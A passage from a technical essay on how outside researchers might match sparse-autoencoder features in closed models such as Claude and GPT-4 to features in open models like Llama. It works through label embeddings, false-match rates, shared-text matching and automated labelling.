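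At low activations, where the labels fitted less well, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The transit feature responded weakly to mechanics' instructions about which holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the poorer fit. The strength of an activation might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond most to central cases and less to related ones. The dictionary might separate concepts imperfectly, or features whose directions aren't quite perpendicular might interfere with each other. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low activations. This last possibility matters most to an outsider, who would then be searching for the wrong concept.

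*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes posted soon after the paper, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. The writer estimated by eye from Anthropic's plot that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and that the median activation would be rated irrelevant to the bridge. The writer compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". The sampled passages on Anthropic's feature pages can hide the problem because they come from evenly spaced levels of activation, so levels the feature rarely reaches get as much room as common ones.

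One reader replied that activations should count in proportion to their strength, since removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. Suppose one activation in ten has strength 10 and concerns the bridge, while the other nine have strength 1 and concern something else. The label fits 10% of the activations but 53% of their total strength. Correlation, the usual measure for open dictionaries, depends roughly on squared strength, and the label fits 92% of that. A Llama feature with the same strong activations would therefore correlate well with Claude's even if their weak activations had nothing in common. But a detector that reported the bridge whenever the feature was active would be wrong nine times out of ten.

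Even an accurate label may fit several features. When Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five features most active on the word "Bridge" were

- the Golden Gate Bridge feature,
- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages,
- one for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate",
- one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and
- one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

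A Llama feature with the label "references to famous bridges" could be the counterpart of at least three of them.

### Comparing labels by embedding

Searching for exact words would miss a label that expresses the same idea differently. A text-embedding model avoids this by turning each label into a vector, so that labels with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The researcher embeds the closed label *c* and every open label *o*ⱼ, then computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

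$$s_j = \frac{\mathbf{e}(c)\cdot\mathbf{e}(o_j)}{\|\mathbf{e}(c)\|\,\|\mathbf{e}(o_j)\|}$$

Sorting the open labels by this score gives a list of candidates. In an invented example, the list for "Golden Gate Bridge" begins with "references to San Francisco and the Bay Area" at 0.74, "mentions of bridges and tunnels" at 0.71 and "references to gates and entrances" at 0.66.

These scores mean little by themselves, because many embedding models give fairly high scores even to unrelated texts. The researcher needs a null distribution, the distribution of scores between unrelated labels. One way to build it is to pair closed labels with open labels at random. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, almost every random pair is unrelated, and 100 closed labels give about 13 million pairs, enough to estimate how often unrelated labels reach even a very high score. It's better to build a separate distribution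 for each closed label, because a vague label such as "Dialogue" will be moderately similar to many others, and a score that is ordinary for it may be remarkable for "Rosalind Franklin".

Finally, someone has to read the best candidates and decide which count. Templeton and colleagues made the same decision when checking whether their dictionaries had features for particular people, cities and chemical elements. They required the label to single out the concept as the most important part of the feature. "Mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a Feynman feature, but the same label with "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did. An outsider could adopt this rule, ideally before seeing any candidates.

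Without such a rule, the result depends heavily on who compares the labels. The same notes on Anthropic's paper compare the labels of 22 safety-related features from Claude's smallest dictionary with those from the largest. The writer found a related label for 7 of them and took this as evidence that dictionaries do not find a consistent set of features. Some of the 7 pairs are loose, such as "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with a feature about people fooling or tricking others. But the comparison covered only the features that Anthropic had chosen to list. A reader of the notes bet, with 80% confidence, that Anthropic's map of the whole dictionary would show at least some of the missing counterparts, and the writer agreed that the list might be incomplete. So the comparison can't establish how many features recur, even between two dictionaries for the same model.

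### How wording distorts the scores

Anthropic's labels range from short names, such as "Transit infrastructure", to full descriptions, such as "Concept of immaterial or non-physical spiritual beings like ghosts, souls, or angels". Many of the Llama labels that Ronge and colleagues quote begin with "references to" or "mentions of". An embedding reflects all the words of a label, so two labels can score higher because they have the same length or opening phrase.

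In a crude embedding that gives each word its own axis, "references to coffee" and "references to taxation" share two of their three words, so their cosine similarity is 0.67. "References to coffee" and "espresso drinks" share no words and score 0. A real embedding model would do much better because it represents espresso and coffee as related, but shared phrasing can still raise a wrong candidate's score above a right one's.

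The researcher can remove stock openings from the labels and compare short names only with short names. Subtracting the average vector of each company's labels also helps because it removes what those labels have in common. The most thorough solution is to have one language model rewrite every label from example passages, but this requires suitable passages for both dictionaries.

Labels also differ because their writers saw different evidence. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relabelled features by showing a language model ten documents that activated a feature and ten that didn't, and asking what was present only in the first group. These labels should be more precise than those based on activating passages alone. But outsiders can relabel only the open dictionary this way, so better labels for Llama may look even less like Anthropic's labels for Claude.

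Some labels are too vague to be worth matching. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model screens features and gives low marks to umbrella labels and to lists whose items don't share one property. Llama has a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", which would probably fail this screen. The embedding of such a label falls between those of its parts, so it can turn up in searches for both birds and aircraft without being a good match for either.

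Embeddings also tend to capture topic better than attitude. Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for criticism of left-wing politics and another for criticism of right-wing politics. Their labels share most of their words, and a Llama label such as "political criticism" would be about equally close to both.

Two features can be nearly identical and still have unrelated labels. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared a dictionary trained on machine-learning papers with one trained on astronomy papers. Ten pairs of features had cosine similarities above 0.95 and very similar activations, yet their meanings had little in common, probably because each label described what the feature picked out in its own field. Claude's and Llama's labels also come from different text collections, so a search by label could miss such matches.

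The same study also ran a more direct test, using one feature's label to predict another feature's activations. For a group of astronomy features about machine learning, it replaced each label with that of the closest feature in the machine-learning dictionary. The correlation between predicted and real activations fell by only 0.07. An outsider could run the same test with a Claude label and a Llama feature, since it requires activations only from Llama. Accurate predictions would mean that Claude's label describes the Llama feature, although it might still describe Claude's own feature badly.

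### How many hits are right

Suppose a researcher searches for one Claude label among the 131,072 features of an open dictionary, and sets a threshold that an unrelated label passes only once in 10,000 times. That sounds strict, but about 13 unrelated labels will pass:

$$131{,}072 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 13.1$$

Suppose also that a true counterpart exists 30% of the time, which is roughly the share of features that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B had in common and is probably generous for two different models. If a true counterpart passes the threshold 90% of the time, the search finds an average of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 true counterparts. The share of hits that are right is

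$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 13.1} \approx 2\%$$

A stricter threshold reduces false hits but may also reject true counterparts whose labels are worded slightly differently. If only one unrelated label in a million passes, the expected number of false hits falls to 0.13. If the same threshold rejects 70% of true counterparts, about 41% of hits are right.

Keeping only the top-ranked candidate for each Claude label makes better use of the scores than a threshold alone. If a true counterpart passes the threshold in 27% of searches and ranks first in 80% of those, the top candidate is right in 0.27 × 0.8 = 21.6% of searches. Ranking can never raise this figure above 30%, because the other 70% of searches have no true counterpart, but some label still ranks first.

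To do better, the researcher needs evidence that doesn't come from the labels, such as whether the candidate responds to passages that activated Claude's feature. Suppose a true counterpart passes this second test 80% of the time and a wrong candidate passes 5% of the time. For 100 Claude labels, the expected results are:

| Method | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
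| Keep every label above the threshold | 27 | 1,311 | 2% |
| Keep every label above the threshold that also passes the second test | 22 | 66 | 25% |
| Keep only the top label | 22 | 78 | 22% |
| Keep the top label only if it passes the second test | 17 | 4 | 82% |

The last method gives an answer for only 21 of the 100 labels, but most of its answers are right.

Experiments on image models give some support for combining evidence in this way. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) produced two explanations of each feature, one from the images that activated it most and the other from a language model's description of a blank image while they steered the feature. They embedded both explanations and measured their similarity. The more similar the two were, the better the first explanation scored on most measures of quality.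 The experiment tested whether an explanation fits its own feature, so it supports the principle of using independent evidence more than any particular way of matching features between two models.

The 5% figure assumes that the wrong candidate is unrelated to the concept. The top candidates will usually be related features, such as one for suspension bridges or San Francisco, and passages about the Golden Gate Bridge may well activate those too. If wrong candidates pass the second test half the time, the share of correct matches in the last row falls from 82% to 31%. A null distribution of unrelated labels doesn't reveal this problem, because these candidates are related to the concept. The second test therefore needs passages that distinguish the concept from related ones, such as passages about other suspension bridges and other parts of San Francisco.

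### Coffee, coffins and exposure

Ronge and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about the Llama side of such a search. They looked in Llama Scope's dictionaries, which cover the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge one, with a clear meaning and an ordinary pattern of activation. They did not look for the bridge itself or embed labels. Each of the model's 32 layers has its own dictionary of 32,768 features, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

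The chosen feature, in layer 18, had the label "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a passage about a café, it was active on "coffee", "espresso" and nearby words, and it was also active on German and Japanese translations. It was not active on some specialist terms, including "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". Raising the feature's activation made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

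They also adapted Anthropic's specificity scale. They wrote sentences to fit each of the four levels, from quantum physics at 0 to a man sipping a cappuccino at 3, and measured how active the feature was, whereas Anthropic had rated passages that activated the feature. The highest and average activations both rose with each level. This method comes closer to testing whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present, a question Anthropic found hard to answer. However, the average left out tokens on which the feature was inactive, so it did not count misses.

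The same layer has four other features with coffee in their labels. For each of the five, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases that fitted its label especially well, then measured how strongly all five features responded to them. If the labels were reliable, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own list.

| List written for the label | Score of that feature | Highest score on the list |
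|---|---|---|
| references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 (coffee-related experiences) |
| mentions of coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02 (the same feature) |
| references to coffee and coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 (cafés and coffee culture) |
| references to cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18 (the same feature) |
| references to coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 (coffee and related terms) |

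Only two of the five features came first on their own lists. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels don't distinguish the five, which is slightly too strong, since the café feature led its list clearly. But if Claude had a feature labelled "the cultural significance of coffee", a label search would rank the Llama feature in the last row first, although another feature responded almost four times as strongly to the relevant words.

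Part of the trouble may be how Ronge and colleagues tested the features. The drinks feature in the first row was active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" by itself. Testing it on isolated words was bound to underestimate it, so whole sentences are a better way to check a candidate.

Across all 32 layers, more than 150 features mention coffee in their labels, and three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, share the label "references to coffee". An embedding model must give all three the same score, yet they responded differently to the same text. The one in layer 29 was active on the token "coff", so it responded to both "coffee" and "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin", so the feature's effect matched its activations but not its label. Similarly,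 a layer 18 feature labelled as being about Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals".

Searching every layer also produces more chance matches. Llama Scope's 32 dictionaries contain just over a million features, so about 105 unrelated labels would pass the one-in-10,000 threshold, compared with the 3 expected in a single layer. Claude's dictionaries cover only the middle of the model, so it makes sense to search only Llama's middle layers, where Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best.

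A label can also be too narrow. Another feature in layer 18 has the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on exposure to noise and to new ideas, as the label suggests, but also on a photographer's choice of exposure. It seems to respond to the word "exposure" in any sense. Because of the label, a researcher might wrongly match it to a hazard feature in Claude, or reject it as a match for a feature that responds to the word "exposure".

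Activation density can help identify some of the worst labels. A feature in layer 15 labeled as being about climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens, which a label search would not have shown.

### What a defender of Anthropic can answer

Anthropic claimed that its method finds interpretable features, and Ronge and colleagues confirm this for Llama. Besides the coffee feature, they describe features for expressions of regret, hypothetical phrases such as "would have", and lists, all of which behaved as labelled. Templeton and colleagues never said that every feature has a clear meaning. They rated randomly chosen features as more specific than neurons from the preceding layer, but this comparison does not measure how many labels are wrong.

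A defender can also separate the label from the feature. The "exposure" feature is easy to understand once someone notices that it responds to a word, and o4-mini mislabeled it. Claude's dictionary also has features for single words, such as "alone", and Anthropic published them as such. Ronge and colleagues argue that features for strings of letters undermine the aim of finding human concepts. That objection is strong against a feature shared by "coffee" and "coffin", but much weaker against one for "exposure". But separating the label from the feature doesn't help someone who is matching by label, because the search compares only labels.

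The difference in scale is another reasonable reply. Each Llama dictionary has 32,768 features, while Claude's largest has about 12 million live ones, and a larger dictionary might well give coffee and coffins separate features. It would also contain more neighbours with similar labels, so better features wouldn't necessarily be easier to match. The coffin feature comes from layer 29 of 32, close to where the model produces its next token, whereas Anthropic worked at the middle layer because it expected more abstract features there. That may explain the coffin feature, but the "exposure" and "Morocco" features come from layer 18.

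Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They chose their examples by hand, from one fairly small model with labels from one labeller, so their results don't give an error rate. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to rely on features for safety. This is a fair point about safety, but a researcher planning a label search needs the error rate. Measuring it would take a random sample of a few hundred middle-layer features, with each label tested on new passages that include near misses such as "coffin".

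## GPT-4's published examples run through an open model

When a company publishes passages that activated a feature, outsiders can run them through an open model and look for features that are active at the same points. OpenAI's June 2024 release includes such passages for tens of thousands of GPT-4 features. This method doesn't rely on labels, which may be badly worded, but the result still depends on which passages the company chose to show.

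### What OpenAI released

Gao and colleagues trained the GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from a layer near the end of the model, where they expected many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Only 7% of the 16 million features were dead, compared with about 65% in Claude's largest dictionary. They describe some of the features as fairly complex, including ones for a single concept in several languages and for technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

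The dictionary is still an incomplete account of GPT-4. When Gao and colleagues replaced the layer's real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They also lacked the compute to train the dictionary until it stopped improving.

The viewer shows passages on which a chosen feature was active. OpenAI said at launch that these activations came from the "uncopyrighted" version of The Pile, a public text collection, instead of its internal training data. It also said that only 65,536 features were available, which is about one in 250. If OpenAI did not select them for any particular quality, the GPT-4 counterpart of a given open feature has about the same chance of being in the viewer. A search that starts from an open feature will therefore nearly always fail, so it makes sense to start from a GPT-4 feature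 and search the open model.

Some features in the viewer are hard to name. Willison tried it on the day of its release and picked out feature 5140, which seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions and passing information to the Admiralty. Searching by label would be little help with a feature like that. But if a single feature in the open model is active on all of these passages, its other examples might show what they have in common.

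OpenAI's announcement still linked to the viewer in June 2026, but that doesn't guarantee the viewer works, so anyone planning a study should save the passages first. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* now opens with a notice, dated February 2026, that the company has deprecated its demonstration and API. Outsiders can no longer count on being able to compare that API with the dictionary whose weights Goodfire released.

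OpenAI published much more for GPT-2 small than for GPT-4. Its code repository, *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), contains trained dictionaries for several points within GPT-2 small's layers and the code for the viewer, but lists no weights for GPT-4. The repository's sample script feeds GPT-2 a sentence, computes every feature's activation on every token, and measures the reconstruction error. Neuronpedia hosts some of the GPT-2 dictionaries for browsing, in versions with about 32,000 and 128,000 features.

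### Matching by shared text

The following procedure combines parts that researchers have published separately, mostly for open dictionaries.

1. Collect the published passages for one GPT-4 feature and note which tokens were active, with their strengths if the viewer gives them.
2. Find each passage in The Pile and restore the text that came before it.
3. Run the passages through an open model and record every feature's activation on every token.
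4. Align the two models' tokens.
5. Rank the open features by how well their activations agree with the published ones.

The second step matters because the passages in OpenAI's announcement begin in the middle of a sentence. GPT-4 may have had up to 63 tokens of context before the one that activated the feature, and an open model given only the visible words would lack that context. Restoring the text also helps avoid accidental matches. If every excerpt places the strongest token near the middle, an open feature that responds to position could match the published activations by coincidence. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found two position-dependent features in GPT-2 small, one increasingly active later in the context and the other increasingly active earlier.

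The researcher also has to choose a layer. GPT-4's dictionary covers a point five-sixths of the way through the model, which corresponds to about layer 27 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. No one knows whether layers at the same relative depth in two models do equivalent work, so trying several neighbouring layers is also worthwhile, though it produces more chance matches.

Tokens need aligning because two models may divide the same word differently. Ognev and colleagues solved this for their four models by extending a method that Jiralerspong and Bricken had devised for two. It starts a window of text in each model's token sequence and keeps extending the shorter window until both contain the same text. Suppose GPT-4 divided "imperfection" into "im", "perfect" and "ion", while the open model divided it into "imper" and "fection". The alignment would go as follows:

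| GPT-4's window | Open model's window | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| im | imper | Extend GPT-4's window |
| imperfect | imper | Extend the open model's window |
| imperfect | imperfection | Extend GPT-4's window |
| imperfection | imperfection | Close both windows and start new ones |

Ognev and colleagues then compare the activations at the last token of each window, here "ion" and "fection". A language model's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point, so both models have read the same text by the end of a window. But this comparison ignores activations earlier in the window. If GPT-4's feature were active on "perfect" but not on "ion", the comparison would leave out the published activation. Such omissions matter little in a study of millions of tokens but are serious with 20 passages. A researcher with so little text could instead take the highest activation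 within each window, although the two models would then sometimes have read slightly different amounts of the word.

Pearson correlation works for the ranking if the viewer gives activation strengths. If it shows only which tokens were active, a simple alternative is to divide the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. Suppose a GPT-4 feature is active on 40 tokens in its published passages. An open feature active on 36 of these and 4 other tokens scores 36/44, or 0.82, while one active on all 40 and 200 others scores 40/240, or 0.17.

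Features should be compared on individual tokens rather than whole passages because unrelated features can easily match on passages by chance. An unrelated feature active on a random 5% of tokens would be active somewhere in a 64-token passage about 96% of the time, and in all of 20 such passages about 47% of the time. The chance that it would be active on the token where the GPT-4 feature is strongest in each of the 20 passages is practically zero.

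### Five passages about flaws

This ranking might add information to a feature's label. For example, OpenAI labelled one GPT-4 feature as concerning flawed things, especially people. Three of its five published passages contain "perfect" or a related word such as "perfection". The other two, about software having warts and people putting their hope in the wrong places, do not. An open feature for the word "perfect" could therefore match only some of the passages, and should rank below one that also responds to warts and misplaced hope.

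One of the passages doesn't fit the label well. Its writer marvels at how the brain presents another person in three dimensions, with "Not the slightest blurring", and describes nothing flawed. Perhaps the feature responds to how close things come to an ideal, whether or not they reach it. If so, searching by label would favour an open feature for flaws, while matching on the published passages would favour one that responds to both flaws and perfection. But the odd passage could just as well be one of the spurious activations that OpenAI warned about, and five passages are too few to tell.

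OpenAI's release also allows a blind test of the whole procedure on GPT-2 small, because the viewer includes features from that model's dictionaries, which anyone can run. The method would probably do better in this test than on GPT-4, because features in a dictionary of 16 million are likely to be more specific and have more close neighbours.

### What top-activating examples leave out

Most tokens in a published passage did not activate the feature, so the ranking uses some negative evidence and can rule out an open feature that is active on nearly everything. However, these inactive tokens all come from passages that activated the feature strongly elsewhere. The published examples include no text on a related subject in which the feature was never active.

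If a company publishes only a feature's strongest examples, outsiders also see just one end of its activation range. Gao and colleagues describe a GPT-2 small feature whose two ends look completely different. It was active on about 30% of tokens. Its largest activations were always on the first token of a context, usually with a strength between 14.6 and 14.8. Most of its activations were much weaker, came later in the text and had no apparent meaning.

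Every top-activating example of this closed feature would be a first token, so an open feature active only on first tokens would match all of them. But first tokens make up only 1.6% of the text in 64-token contexts, and the open feature would miss about 95% of the closed feature's activations.

Whether that matters depends on what the weak activations are. Gao and colleagues suspect that in this case they are interference from the direction for first tokens. If so, a matching study would lose little by ignoring them. The TopK rule should also help, because it sets many small activations to zero. Gao and colleagues used simple text patterns to predict when features in GPT-2 small activate. The patterns correctly predicted over 1.5 times as many activations for TopK features as for features trained with the older sparsity penalty, and were almost as precise. Weak activations are therefore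 probably less of a problem for OpenAI's dictionary than for Anthropic's.

### A narrow feature inside a broad one

Without negative examples, a very poor match can appear perfect. Suppose a GPT-4 feature is active on the year in court case citations, such as "1954", and that this amounts to 50 tokens per million. An open model's feature that is active on every year in any kind of text is active on those same 50 tokens and 4,950 others.

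The published passages for the GPT-4 feature are all legal texts, and the only years in them are in citations. The two features are active on exactly the same tokens in every passage, so the open feature gets a perfect score. Over a million tokens of ordinary text, the picture is different:

| | Open feature active | Open feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 feature active** | 50 | 0 |
| **GPT-4 feature inactive** | 4,950 | 995,000 |

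Only 1% of the open feature's activations are shared. If both features always have the same strength when active, their correlation, from the same formula as for split features, is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.00005 \times 0.995}{0.005 \times 0.99995}} \approx 0.10$$

which would put this pair far below the usual threshold of 0.7 in a study with two open dictionaries. More top-activating examples wouldn't necessarily help. If GPT-4's feature is active only in legal citations, a thousand passages will agree with the open feature as well as twenty do.

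A published activation density would be enough to reveal the problem. For features that are either on or off, the two densities limit how high the correlation can be. The correlation reaches this limit when the rarer feature is active only where the other is. For rare features, the limit is close to the square root of the ratio of the lower density to the higher. To reach a correlation of 0.7, one feature can be no more than about twice as dense as the other. In the example, the open feature is a hundred times as dense, so the researcher could reject it without comparing any passages. Neuronpedia lists activation density on the pages of open features, but OpenAI's announcement gives none for the feature about flaws.

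The limit is less strict when activations vary in strength, because strong activations dominate a correlation. Suppose the open feature has a strength of 10 on years in legal citations and 1 on all other years, while GPT-4's feature has a constant strength. Their correlation is then about 0.71, even though 99% of the open feature's activations are unrelated to court cases.

Broad matches like this are probably common when the closed dictionary is the larger one. The average density of a dictionary's features is the number active on each token divided by the total number of features. One of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries has 131,072 features, with 32 active on each token, so its features average 244 activations per million tokens. Claude's largest dictionary has about 12 million live features, with fewer than 300 active on each token, so its average is below 25 per million. Many features in the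 smaller dictionary must therefore activate on more tokens than a typical feature in the larger one. Gao and colleagues also found that typical density fell as they added features while keeping the number active per token fixed.

### What random examples can settle

Judging from its top-activating examples, the GPT-4 feature may be active only on years in citations, or on all years but most strongly on those in citations. In the second case, it could be an excellent match for the open feature.

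Random examples can distinguish a feature that is active on all years from one that is active only on years in citations. If GPT-4's feature were active on all years, and 1% of those years were in citations, the chance that three randomly chosen activations would all be in citations would be one in a million. A few random examples are therefore more useful here than a long list of the strongest ones. They need to be drawn at random from all the feature's activations, not evenly across levels of strength as on Anthropic's feature pages.

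The researcher has to sample the open feature's own activations to see that it is too broad, because it is active on every random example of GPT-4's feature. This sampling requires no help from OpenAI. About 99 in 100 of the sampled activations would be on years in news reports, biographies and other ordinary text. Passages published for other GPT-4 features provide another quick check, since a feature for all years would be active on many of them, including ones about music or software. These passages don't count as negative examples for the GPT-4 feature, however, because a page about one feature doesn't show whether another was active on the same text.

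A complete list of a feature's strongest examples also gives a little information about the passages that are not on it. If a company publishes the 20 passages that activated a feature most in a known body of text, every other passage in that text must have activated it less. An open model's feature is then a less convincing match if its strongest activations in the same text are mostly in other passages. To apply this to GPT-4, an outsider would need to know exactly which part of The Pile OpenAI searched, and the viewer's note gives only the name of the collection.

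### Examples depend on the text collection

Gao and colleagues call overly broad explanations an "illusion" of interpretability, citing *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a paper about an earlier language model. An explanation like "stop" for the "don't stop" feature has good recall, because it covers most of the feature's activations, but poor precision, because it also covers much else. Using the open model's feature for years in place of the citation feature would have the same problem, with perfect recall but 1% precision.

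Later work suggests that the choice of text can create such illusions. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* ran an open dictionary over 5,000 texts from The Pile and looked for pairs of features that tended to occur together although their labels had little in common. Features for questions and answers tended to appear with features for software, and features for biography with features for categories. Both patterns arose because The Pile contains many Stack Exchange pages, where people ask and answer questions about programming, and many Wikipedia articles about people that include lists of categories.

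This problem directly affects matching GPT-4's features, because the viewer's passages also come from The Pile. Suppose GPT-4 has a feature for the question-and-answer format, and the feature's published passages are all from programming forums. An open model's feature for software problems might be active in every passage, perhaps on many of the same tokens. A researcher could test the open feature on questions about cooking, but cannot run GPT-4's feature on them.

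The Pile's uncopyrighted version also lacks several parts of the original collection, including two sets of books and two sets of subtitles. A GPT-4 feature that responds mainly to film dialogue might therefore have its strongest published examples in interviews or chat logs, and a reader could easily mistake it for a feature of those. Giving more weight to matches that hold across passages from several sources is safer. If all the passages come from one website, the researcher should assume that both features respond partly to the site's format until there is evidence otherwise.

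### Open dictionaries as readers of closed models' text

An outsider can also always get a closed model's answers and easily run them through an open dictionary to see which features are active. *Interpretable Embeddings* did this on a large scale, with Llama 3.3 70B as the "reader" and a Goodfire dictionary of 65,536 features. For each document, it recorded each feature's highest activation on any token. It then compared how often each feature was active in different models' answers to the same prompts.

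One experiment in the study compared Grok-4, a closed model from xAI, with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. After a language model had checked the proposed differences against the answers, Grok-4 stood out for clarifying ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and inviting further interaction 46 points more often. One prompt described eggs being added to and removed from a carton, then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4's answer noted that the puzzle had never mentioned a basket and went through several possible meanings of the question. Asking language models to find the differences directly required processing 2 to 8 times as many tokens as this method. In a separate case study of successive OpenAI models, the method found increasingly nuanced answers that acknowledged trade-offs.

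It would be tempting to conclude that Grok-4 has a feature for ambiguity like the one in Llama. The calculation gives no support for this. If *d* is a document, the value recorded for feature *i* is

$$v_i(d) = \max_{t \in d} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

where **x**ₜ is Llama's activation on token *t*. Nothing in the formula comes from Grok-4 except the text. If a person had typed the same answer word for word, every value would be identical. *Interpretable Embeddings* makes the same distinction, describing its method as a way of interpreting data, which needs only one reader model whichever model wrote the text.

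The answers are evidence about behaviour. If Grok-4 regularly notices ambiguities, something in its computation must allow it to. But that could be many features acting together, or one feature that responds to a much broader concept, such as a question that can't be answered as written. A model could also have a feature for recognising insults and never write an insult, so we can't tell from the lack of insults in its answers whether the feature exists.

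Matching by shared text is different because the published passages come with GPT-4's own activations. Without those, a researcher could learn only what Llama's dictionary can detect in the text, even if GPT-4 had written it. The study also found labels for only 61,521 of that dictionary's 65,536 features, possibly because Goodfire had removed many of the labels for harmful content. A comparison that relied on these labels might therefore miss a difference in harmful behaviour even if it was plain in the answers.

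## Automated explanations as a common language between models

A feature's label and a handful of passages are text, so a language model can read them as easily for Claude's features as for Llama's. A researcher can have a single model label the features of both dictionaries. Alternatively, they can use the label of a closed feature to predict where that feature is active, then look for an open feature that is active in the same places. Both methods depend on how well a label describes its feature.

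### Writing and scoring a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a public pipeline for labelling whole dictionaries. They recorded every feature's activations over ten million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. They put the cost at $200 per million features.

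The choice of passages affects the label. Using only the most strongly activating passages often gave concise labels that fit those passages but missed the rest of the feature's activations. Sampling evenly across the activation range sometimes gave labels too broad to be informative.

Simulation, the original way to score a label, correlates a language model's predictions with the feature's real activations. This is expensive, so researchers usually run it on a small mix of top-activating and random passages. Paulo and colleagues instead treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier and test it in two cheaper ways:

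- In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activated the feature.

For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the scorer in detection should accept "Please don't stop here" and reject a passage about gardening. In fuzzing, it should accept the first passage when "stop" is marked and reject the same passage when "here" is marked. EleutherAI, which built the pipeline, reported in 2024 that the average of the two scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores.

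Both tests tend to pass labels that are too broad. EleutherAI's detection test used 20 random passages on which the feature was inactive. If the word "stop" appears once in 10,000 tokens, 20 passages of 32 tokens have about a 6% chance of containing it, so an overly broad label such as "the word stop" will usually pass without a mistake. EleutherAI also tried a harder test, taking the inactive passages from features with similar directions, but an outsider can't do this for a closed feature.

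Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices made in the pipeline. Its simulation method predicts one number from 0 to 10 for each text, whereas the original method predicts a value for each token. If a company published a simulation score of 0.8, it would also have to publish its procedure for outsiders to be able to use the score.

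Even a good procedure of this kind measures only when a feature is active. A label with a poor detection score may still describe what its feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words related to reputation, but no simple description fitted its inputs, and its detection score was 0.6. They therefore added a score for a feature's effects. They steer the model with the feature and measure how much more likely another language model judges the proposed description to be after reading the steered text.

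### One explainer for both dictionaries

If one model writes the labels for both dictionaries, most differences in labeling style disappear. The researcher gives it the published passages for a closed feature. For each open feature, they give it the same number of top-activating passages from the same text collection, cut to the same length and with the active tokens marked in the same way. They can then compare the new labels' embeddings, as in the search for Claude's labels in Llama.

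The researcher can also measure how consistent the explainer is by splitting a feature's 20 passages into two sets of ten, having the explainer label each set separately, and comparing the two labels. Both labels describe the same feature, so their similarity shows what score to expect from a correct match. If such pairs typically score 0.75, rejecting every candidate below 0.9 would be a mistake. The test requires only passages, so it also works for features in the closed dictionary.

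Relabelling can't remove the bias that comes from using top-activating examples, and it introduces the same bias into the open feature's label. EleutherAI found that labels written from the strongest passages did worse across the full range of activations than labels written from an even sample. The researcher could use an even sample for the open feature, but then the two labels would again be based on different kinds of evidence, which relabelling was meant to prevent.

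An outside researcher can partly check the new label for a closed feature. Detection requires passages on which the feature was inactive, but fuzzing needs only passages with the active tokens marked. The researcher could write the label from half of the published passages and use the other half for fuzzing, marking the wrong tokens in some of them. However, Paulo and colleagues warn that a label can do well in fuzzing by naming the right tokens and ignoring the context. For example, the label "years" would pass for a feature active only on years in legal citations, and the researcher would then wrongly match it to a feature for all years.

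### A closed label as a classifier

The second approach compares the closed feature's label with the open features' activations instead of their labels. A language model reads a shared corpus and uses only the label to predict where the closed feature is active. The researcher then runs the open model on the same corpus and correlates these predictions with each open feature's activations. The labels "espresso drinks" and "references to coffee" are worded differently, but they lead to predictions of activity on many of the same tokens. The language model only has to read the corpus once for each closed feature, because the same predictions can be correlated with all 131,072 open features.

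Reading the text takes the most work, because an average feature in Claude's largest dictionary is active on fewer than 25 tokens per million, so even ten million tokens would contain fewer than 250 examples. One way to read less is to have an embedding model select passages related to the label, add a random sample of other text, and weight the two groups by their actual shares of the corpus. Without the weights, the passages chosen for relevance would dominate the correlation.

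Predictions that correlate well with an open feature may still describe Claude's feature badly, and there is an exact limit on what we can conclude from the two correlations together.

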